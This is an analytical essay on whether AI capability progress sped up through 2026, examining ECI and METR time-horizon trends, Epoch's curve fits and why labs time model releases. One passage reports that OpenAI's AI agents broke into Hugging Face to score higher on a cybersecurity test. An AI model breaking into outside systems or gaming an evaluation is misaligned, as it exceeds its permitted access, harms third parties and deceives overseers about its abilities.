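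The minimum period between compared models changes the measured rate of improvement for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 Pro came 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex and improved on it at a rate of 30 points a year, five times the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models that don't reason. With a minimum of three months, the comparison is instead with GPT-5 Pro, which came 149 days before GPT-5.4 Pro, and the rate falls to 20 points a year, or 3.4 times Epoch's baseline.

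The choice of baseline matters even more. From GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024 to o1 in December, OpenAI's best score rose at about 19 points a year, because o1 brought the large gains from reasoning. Against that baseline, GPT-5.4 Pro has a ratio of only 1.1. Both baselines are defensible, since one covers progress before reasoning models and the other OpenAI's progress in 2024, the year named in its policy.

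The rule is also slow to react. If progress runs at the normal rate for two months and at five times that rate for the third, the three-month average is 2.3 times the normal rate. A new model's gain in capability also occurs before that model can help with research, so the threshold measures the effect of earlier models. Anterola and colleagues regard this slowness as a reason for every company to accept the rule as a minimum standard.

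Crossing the threshold would not prove that AI had caused the acceleration, so Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for a large increase in computing power where the data exist. They add that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause, because defences against misuse would have less time to catch up.

A company can also change the result by choosing when to release a model. With the baseline for Mythos, a gain of 20.5 points in 91 days would just cross the threshold. If the company held the same model back for another 30 days, the ratio would drop to 3.8. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date when a model became available inside the company, which companies don't always publish. They suggest that outside auditors may need access to models before release.

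## Capability measured against calendar time

Anterola and colleagues' rule compares one model with another. Plotting many models' scores against their release dates and fitting a line gives a steadier measure of speed. The slope is the gain per year, and it depends little on how many models the labs release. If the best score rises from 150 to 164 in a year, the rate is 14 points a year, whether the labs released two models or twenty. This method requires scores on the same scale for every model from GPT-4 to the latest Fable.

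### Two scales that cover several years

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because they start out too hard for every model and soon become too easy for the best ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which links these short-lived tests through the models that took several of them. They assume that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

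C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without taking the same test. If model B is one unit better than model A on an easy benchmark, and model C is one unit better than B on a benchmark far too hard for A, then C is two units better than A.

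The best models' scores rose roughly linearly over time. The calculation uses no dates, so this trend is not built into the method. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The other scale has a unit that is easier to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. Its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve for the model's chance of success against that length, and read off the length at which the chance is 50 per cent. The curve has the same S shape as the one behind the ECI:

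chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes two-thirds of two-hour tasks and one-third of eight-hour tasks.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. The time horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a website that charts METR's data up to April 2026. That is about sevenfold growth a year. The ECI has risen by 14 points a year over the same period, so each doubling corresponds to roughly five ECI points.

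The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons used to calculate it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, including tasks that some people failed. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole trend line without changing its slope, and would change the date at which models reach a given task length by about five months.

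### Epoch's search for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI published the most systematic test so far of whether progress has sped up. It used the ECI, the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is time in years.

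| Curve | Formula | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two lines | Separate a and b for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Bent line | A line whose slope may change once | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
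| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A strong research feedback loop would produce the hyperbola. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so on that measure even the single line means that task length grows exponentially.

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later models. It then repeated the test, adding one model to the fit each time, until it reached the end of the data. It had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. To check whether the top ranking depended on a single data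 point, Epoch dropped models one at a time and looked for changes in which curve ranked first.

Epoch repeated the tests on four versions of its data, two of which had a score for every day, not just for release dates. More frequent releases can make such daily scores rise faster than capability does. Suppose capability inside the labs rises by 12 points a year, and each release is the latest internal model. The best public score is on average about 3 points behind the labs if releases come every 180 days, but only half a point behind if they come every 30 days. Switching from the slower schedule to the faster one at New Year would raise the average public score by 14.5 points over the previous year's, although capability inside the labs had risen by only 12.

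One of Epoch's daily versions has this flaw because it carries the best score forward unchanged until the next record. The other interpolates linearly between records. In the example, every record lies on the 12-point-a-year line, so the interpolated scores do too, under either release schedule. Epoch's conclusions also held for the interpolated scores, so more frequent releases can't have created the acceleration it found.

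Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch's September data show both effects in the ECI. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6.

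A fit with two straight lines suggests that progress sped up once, in 2024, and has continued at the new rate. A feedback loop should instead make progress keep accelerating. Epoch could not rule that out, because on any single measure several accelerating curves fit nearly as well. The cause is also uncertain, because within months of introducing reasoning models, labs also began to use much more computing power when running models and much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The date is approximate too. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40 per cent acceleration in the time horizon to October.

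WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and labs have not been training for these conditions. That would explain the result if the speed-up came from training on particular kinds of work. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

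### The November record

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is the best candidate for a break from the 14-point trend. Epoch AI gives it a score of 174, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. The 13 record models used to fit the trend line are all within about two points of it. The line reaches 167.9 when extended to 9 November, so Fable 5.2 is six points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch's 90 per cent range for a new record on that date is about 164 to 174, so the model is at the upper edge.

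Epoch confirms that the score is above trend but calls it "just one data point". Each record has a 5 per cent chance of landing above the range by luck. Three models have set records since Epoch fitted the line, so the chance that at least one would land above the range by luck is about 14 per cent.

The trend line and Fable 5.2's score also come from different versions of the index. Epoch recalculates every past score when it adds models and benchmarks, and in November it also changed its statistical method (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average, but Astra's score rose from 166 in early September to 169 by November. If other recent models rose by as much, the trend would now pass through about 171, and Fable 5.2 would be only three points above it.

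Refitting can also change the older trend. GPT-4 scores 126 in Epoch's September data and 122 on Globaia's November chart. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, that revision alone would raise the rate of improvement for non-reasoning models from about 6 points a year to about 8, making the later acceleration look smaller.

Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that ECI scores also depend on how perfect benchmark scores are treated. The ECI formula predicts a score of exactly 100 per cent only for an infinitely capable model, so a perfect score has to be counted as slightly lower. If α is 1, counting it as 99 per cent puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and counting it as 99.9 per cent puts the model 6.9 units above. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

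### Is growth slowing down?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that a plateau fits METR's data as well as exponential growth does. The paper fits an S-shaped curve (sigmoid) to the time horizons of 15 record models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025. METR had argued against a plateau on the grounds that there was no inflection point in the near future.

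The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had fitted its logarithm. When errors are measured in hours, the few newest models with long horizons almost entirely determine the fit, and missing GPT-2's horizon by a factor of ten adds almost nothing to the total error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that they tested theirs on the data they used to fit it.

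A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. If that point came in June 2025, the horizon was more than halfway to its ceiling by December and could never double again. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. By April the best estimate was about 17 hours. These estimates are very uncertain, but a ceiling below 12 hours now looks unlikely.

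Ge and colleagues also had a more interesting model, which multiplied two sigmoids, one for a model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. In this account, exponential growth comes from a series of technologies, each taking off as the last levels out, and it ends when the breakthroughs stop. Epoch's two lines fit this account reasonably well up to early 2026, but the predicted slowdown has not appeared since. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and Fable 5.2 set its record that same month. Ge and colleagues were more persuasive in arguing more generally that nobody can tell from a smooth past trend whether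 the next breakthrough will come in time.

### Mythos and the apparent jump of early 2026

Others, by contrast, thought they saw a new acceleration when Claude Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by only two months. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. But outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's scale got about 161, which was close to the trend.

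Both results can be right, because Anthropic had been behind the trend. Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below Epoch's trend line at release, and Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below. At 161, Mythos would have been 1.5 points above. Anthropic's best model had gained 11 points in four and a half months. About five of those points matched the rise in the trend, about four closed the gap to it, and the remaining 1.5 put Mythos above it.

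Todd considered four explanations for the result. It might be a fluke, which could include Anthropic catching up. It might come from an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Models might have learned general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He found the fluke and the large training run most plausible, and noted that a company can't keep increasing the size of its training runs at that rate.

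The measured acceleration also depends on where the trend is split. According to notes on the Mythos system card, under the title *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic split its capability trend at various earlier models and found that the slope after the split was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the slope before it. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos, which made its score less certain.

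Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big models would also be above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend line in April, and Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. In early September, by Epoch's initial scores, Fable 5.1 was about a point below the line and Astra was slightly above it. The frontier therefore advanced at about the usual speed for five months after Mythos, and no model clearly exceeded the trend until November.

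### What the tests leave out

METR has had trouble finding tasks hard enough for the newest models. In January, METR (2026) wrote that even its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the latest generation could not do, and it warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. At one doubling every 129 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress, so the estimate is of little use for judging whether progress sped up over the previous two months.

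The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America describes two of the new tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR researchers asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Three of Epoch's four measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking gives labs far more feedback to train on. A feedback loop that runs without people would depend on choosing promising lines of research, which is much harder to check.

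Horizons in other fields are often far shorter. METR (2026) found that models had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. A shorter horizon doesn't imply slower growth. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work, from management to law. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tests.

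More doublings of task length a year in office work do not mean that AI was improving faster there than at programming, because each doubling raised the success rate by less. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, a task twice as long reduced the log-odds of success by only 0.08, so 4.4 doublings a year raise a 50 per cent success rate to just 59 per cent. On METR's tasks, success falls much faster with length. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent success rate on 14-hour tasks (slightly longer than Understanding AI's estimate) and 80 per cent on one-hour tasks, which is a drop of 0.36 in the log-odds per doubling. At that rate, 2.8 doublings a year raise a 50 per cent success rate to 74 per cent.

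Doublings of task length aren't equally difficult even within METR's own tests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose almost steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

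Extending the 129-day trend backwards puts frontier models in that easy stretch from about February 2023 to June 2024. Their time horizons could lengthen quickly in that period with little real improvement, so keeping the same doubling time afterwards required faster progress. The time horizon may therefore understate how much progress sped up in 2024, which could be one reason it showed a 40 per cent acceleration while the ECI showed 90 per cent.

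### Comparison with release intervals

Segreto's counts of flagship releases and Epoch's September scores cover the same months up to mid-July 2026.

| Period | Average interval between releases | Rise in best ECI score | Rise per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from 14 March | 38 days | None | None |
| 2024 | 29 days | 16.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 2025 | 14 days | 12.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 2026, to 16 July | 8 days | 7.4 points (14 a year) | 0.3 points |

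Capability accelerated in 2024, the year the release interval shrank least. Over the next year and a half, the interval fell by almost three-quarters, while the best score rose no faster than before. The exact yearly gains are sensitive to the New Year cutoff because o1 came out in December 2024. But the release rate more than tripled, which should have been easy to see in the scores if each release had brought the same gain as before. Instead, the gain per release fell by about as much as the number of releases grew.

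In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon eight days after Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the company was speeding up its releases and that the new model brought only a small gain in intelligence.

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic's release intervals and scores disagreed in the opposite direction. The average interval between its best models lengthened from 49 days to 77, and the only score well above Epoch's trend came at the end of that slower period. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 by 68 days and scored about 10 points more, though some of that difference may come from the changes to the index. If Fable 5.2 does mark the start of faster progress, release dates could not show it, because the acceleration began with a larger gain after an ordinary interval.

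## Why labs release models when they do

Release dates may not track research progress, because after engineers finish a model, the company decides when to let customers use it. Faster research lets engineers finish sooner, but the release date also depends on safety tests, rivals, investors and governments.

### Completion dates and release lag

The release lag is the time between a lab finishing a model and releasing it. Each release date is a completion date plus a lag, so

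release interval = days between completions + change in lag

A constant lag between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't change the interval between releases. If a lab finishes a model every 120 days and always waits 200 days to release it, its releases are 120 days apart. If the lab then streamlines its testing and cuts the lag to 80 days over three releases, those releases come closer together, even though it still finishes a model every 120 days.

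| Model | Finished | Lag | Released | Days since last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | 200 days | Day 200 | – |
| B | Day 120 | 160 | Day 280 | 80 |
| C | Day 240 | 120 | Day 360 | 80 |
| D | Day 360 | 80 | Day 440 | 80 |
| E | Day 480 | 80 | Day 560 | 120 |

For three releases in a row, the interval is 80 days instead of 120 because the lag between finishing a model and releasing it is falling. The lab finishes models at the same rate throughout. When the lag stops falling, the interval returns to 120 days, and an observer might think research had slowed down.

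A single delay produces a long interval followed by a short one. If a lab that normally releases a model every 120 days holds one back for 30 days and releases the next on schedule, the intervals are 120, 150, 90 and 120 days. The middle two alone would look like a sharp acceleration.

The lag between training and release can be as long in practice as in the example. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. It spent that time testing the model and adjusting its behaviour, so some of the lag was technical work that better AI tools might have shortened.

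Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before announcing it on 7 April 2026. In March it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. At first, only selected outside organisations could use the model. The general public got Fable 5, the first of Anthropic's more powerful new line, on 9 June, at least ten weeks after staff had started using Mythos. The date of internal use is the important one for a research feedback loop, because researchers can use a model to help build its successor as soon as they have it.

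A company can shorten the intervals between its releases by reducing its lag, but the total reduction can't exceed its starting lag, because a lag can't fall below zero. Anthropic's average interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in the first half of 2026, a reduction of 87 days on each of five intervals, or 435 days in total. If Anthropic had still been finishing a model every 116 days, it would have needed a starting lag of more than 14 months, twice as long as GPT-4's. Shorter testing may have contributed, but Anthropic must also have been finishing models more often.

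### Updates to existing models and parallel training

A lab can finish models more often without doing research any faster, because post-training an existing base model takes much less time than pretraining a new one. Suppose a lab pretrains a new base every 180 days and releases one model from each. If it also releases two post-trained updates to each base, the average interval between its releases falls from 180 days to 60, even though it pretrains no faster.

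In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, cites Noah Faro, the technical lead at the AI finance start-up Farsight. He classed most of the week's updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google as point releases built on existing models. He considered GPT-6 Astra different, which makes it the week's only clear case of a new model by his account.

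More computing power also lets a lab train several models at once:

number of runs at once = total computing power / computing power per run

A growing supply of chips shortens the interval between releases only if a lab chooses to use some of them for additional training runs. If its computing power grows fourfold while each run needs twice as much, the lab can do twice as many runs at once and finish one twice as often. If it instead puts all the extra chips into larger runs, the interval doesn't change.

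SwiftAlerts adds that cheaper training allows more cycles per quarter, and cites FlashAttention-4, a program that handles one of the main calculations in a language model. In March 2026 it reached 71 per cent of the theoretical maximum speed of Nvidia's B200 chip. This could explain only a limited speedup, because even a perfect program would do that calculation just 1.4 times as fast, and a model needs many other calculations too. Nor does it explain why some labs sped up and others didn't, since anyone can use FlashAttention's published code.

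### Customers, rivals and investors

The companies have given more ordinary reasons for releasing models more often than AI speeding up the research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in September 2026 that all the labs were speeding up, partly because everyone had come back from their summer holidays. His explanation fits a busy September better than a trend lasting several years, but a busy September is enough to change the averages in a count that ends that month.

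Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, told CNBC that the labs were competing for shares of customers' budgets, trying to keep up with each other and to remind developers that they were innovating at least as fast as anyone else. 新智元 reported that on 22 September OpenAI released two GPT-6 models at half the previous price and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at 40 per cent less than its predecessor. A company can use a new release to announce a price cut, regardless of how much more capable the model is.

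Labs that wait also lose customers. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, which put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks. Most of the AI traffic went to models less than two months old. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, it keeps 37 per cent after 60 days and 14 per cent after 120, so a company that releases a model every four months would lose most of its traffic between launches. But frequent releases also cause fast switching, since customers can only switch this quickly if labs keep releasing new models. Some customers will also be switching to a newer model from the same lab.

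Customers want only so many new models. Zhen Lu, the head of the AI start-up Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem and that companies had to keep promoting themselves to get noticed. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the start-up Clockwork Systems, said that if he wanted to compare ten models for a task, he might test only five.

Rivals may also copy each other's timing. Abbasi thought it was no coincidence that so many updates came in the same week. Faro said companies can guess their competitors' plans, for example by watching how much cloud computing is available, since they all rent it from the same few suppliers. But matching a rival's date doesn't by itself make a lab faster. A company that brings a launch forward by ten days shortens one interval and lengthens the next by ten days, unless it also brings the next launch forward.

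CNBC thought competition was especially intense between Anthropic and OpenAI because both were approaching stock-market listings, with private investors valuing each at nearly $1 trillion. A company about to sell shares has a reason to appear ahead. 钛媒体's article on "release inflation", *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, argues that this incentive affected GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and stressed how cheaply it completed tasks. OpenAI had just reported a quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, so it needed to show investors that its costs were falling.

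The same article contains a simpler explanation for the suggestive timing. OpenAI had planned to release the model's predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but held it back because of safety and alignment problems. It then spent about a month retraining the model and gave it a new version number. That delay would account for a November release even if no rival were about to list its shares.

### Firefox's move to six-week releases

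A company can greatly shorten its release interval just by deciding to, as Mozilla did with its web browser, Firefox. Mozilla used to release a new version when the planned features were ready. Firefox 4 came out in March 2011, 425 days after version 3.6. Mozilla then switched to a fixed six-week schedule, as Google had done for Chrome the year before. If a feature wasn't ready, it waited for the next version. The next four intervals were 91, 56, 42 and 42 days. Firefox had taken more than six years to go from version 1.0 to version 4, and it reached version 9 nine months later.

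Releases can become more frequent without self-improvement, as Mozilla's did when it began releasing its work in smaller pieces, with several versions in progress at once. Each version spent about six weeks in each of three stages of development and testing, so a new feature still took 12 to 18 weeks to reach most users.

Firefox's release interval never returned to its old length, unlike the one in the earlier example with the falling lag. Faster testing shortens the interval only while testing time keeps falling, but a company can go on releasing smaller pieces indefinitely. Firefox's interval fell from 425 days to 91, 56 and then 42, and stayed at about six weeks until 2020, when Mozilla decided on four. Extrapolating from the earlier drop would have wrongly predicted weekly versions before long.

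AI labs have less freedom over release timing than Mozilla, because a pretraining run can't be split into six-week pieces that each produce a finished model. But point releases give them much of the same flexibility. Segreto's "one-time unlock", in which labs stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship, resembles Mozilla's switch to six-week releases.

### Government intervention and the August lull

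In the summer of 2026, the US government began to affect release dates directly. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launching it, and OpenAI could not release GPT-5.6 to everyone until the government had reviewed it. In July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* said that the only important question about a new language model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

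These interventions made early July look busier than it otherwise would have. The newsletter codingwithroby lists five frontier models for 1 to 16 July: Fable 5, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3. Without the government's interventions, the list might have had three, because Fable 5 was only returning after its 19-day suspension and OpenAI had already shown GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June.

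In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. If every review took 30 days, the first would lengthen one interval at each company by 30 days, but later intervals would be unaffected because every later model would be delayed equally. Reviews of varying length would make the intervals more irregular. Reviews would lengthen intervals permanently only if the reviewers couldn't keep up. If reviewers could clear only one model per company every 90 days, no company could release models more often than that, however quickly it finished them.

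By mid-August, frontier releases seemed to have slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and considered several explanations. The labs might fear what their newest models could do, be trying to control their spending before listing their shares, or have run out of computing power. Cynics suspected them of trying to shut out competitors.

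There is good evidence that safety was at least part of the reason. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI also said it was pausing development of some models while it investigated wider problems with their behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

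OpenAI's release dates don't show the August pause. The company released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, while its best models over the previous few months had been 70 days apart on average, so the dates alone would have suggested that OpenAI had sped up. A pause in development mostly delays models that are still some way from release.

At Anthropic, by contrast, release dates may have made progress look slower than it was. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Yet about twelve weeks passed that summer between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a longer gap than between any other consecutive pair of Anthropic's best models since Opus 4.5. Amodei was arguing for a slowdown, so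 he had a reason to emphasise the speed. But his claim could be consistent with the longer gap if Anthropic was finishing models sooner and holding them longer before release.

OpenAI's cancelled October launch had a similar effect. GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its replacement came out after 75. If the original launch had gone ahead, the average of OpenAI's two latest intervals between best models would have been 42 to 57 days instead of 66. That would have been weak evidence of acceleration, since it covers only two intervals, but OpenAI's decision to hold the model back removed that evidence.

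### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described several delays at the company. Some news reports treated the delays as a single six-week pause in releasing the next model, but they affect different stages of the work.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The delay pushes back the model's completion, so it won't appear in the release record until well into 2027, and it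 may never appear if Anthropic fills the gap with updates to existing models.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The pause adds directly to the release lag. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Only this limit on employee use directly slows a research feedback loop, and it doesn't necessarily change any public release date.

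A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pretraining delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the dates, but Anthropic's staffing changes suggest that it was doing more than calling its normal schedule a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

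Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. But it counts a little against the idea that shareholders force a listed company to release models as fast as it can.

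Most of the work continues during a pretraining delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, then use what they learn in the postponed run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that studies how AI might automate AI research. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

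A release date can thus shift much more than the underlying progress does. Suppose a lab usually releases its best model every 70 days, and a 42-day delay stretches one interval to 112 days. Under the fixed-step rule, an observer would infer that research had run at less than two-thirds of its usual speed. If Lifland's estimate is right, the delay represents a loss of only a few days of progress.

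Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week delay if the company keeps it up throughout a takeoff. In that case, the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

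The shorter wait has the larger effect because it applies to every generation of models. If each generation takes 60 days to help produce the next, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 23 per cent longer. If AI shortens the cycle to 14 days, the same wait doubles it. But the company could still sell each model to the public during those 14 days, so the shorter wait might not change release dates even though it slows the feedback loop more.

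### Would a large speedup still show?

Defenders of the release-date test can reply that a large enough acceleration would outweigh all of this, and they are right about changes in release lag. If research became five times as fast, a lab that had finished a model every 120 days would finish one every 24. To keep its releases 120 days apart, it would have to hold each model 96 days longer than the last. The fifth model would be held 384 days longer than the first, and few companies could keep that up if their customers abandon old models within months.

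The reply is weaker if labs choose which models to release. A lab that finishes a model every 24 days could release only every fifth one, keeping its releases 120 days apart with a larger improvement between them. No backlog would build up, so it could do this indefinitely.

Anthropic provides a test with a smaller speedup. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of this was due to help from AI. Under the fixed-step rule, Anthropic's release intervals should have halved. The average interval across all its models fell by almost 40 per cent during the year, but Opus models kept arriving about every 60 days, and the interval between Anthropic's best models grew. If METR is right, a doubling of research speed does not reliably show up in release dates.

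Competition can't fully explain the speedup either, because labs in the same market didn't all speed up. Google sold to many of the same customers as Anthropic and OpenAI, and its researchers had developed much of the technology behind all three companies' models, but it still fell behind in the first half of 2026. That summer, Mollick remarked in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that Google hadn't released a new model for a while. Siegler suspected a mixture of internal politics, lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI. Something inside Anthropic and OpenAI must have helped them release models faster, and AI-assisted research is a reasonable candidate.

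Meta's releases are harder to explain that way. After more than a year without a frontier model, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and version 1.3 on 2 September, 55 days later. Anthropic was releasing Opus models about as often. Either Meta had quickly acquired a feedback loop of its own, or a well-funded lab can keep up that pace for a while without a strong one.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had an advantage over Google in recruiting. SwiftAlerts notes that in the same week of June, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models, joined OpenAI. These moves came too late to explain the earlier speedup, but talented researchers may have been choosing the faster labs for some time.

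The stock-market listings are a more serious problem for Mollick's comparison. The two labs he thought were speeding up were also the two preparing to sell shares, while Google and Meta had been public companies for years. If Anthropic had been hurrying its releases to impress investors, they should have slowed after its listing. But it has now paused some releases for safety reasons, so a slowdown in the coming months could happen whether or not it had been hurrying them.

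## Measurements of research speed inside the labs

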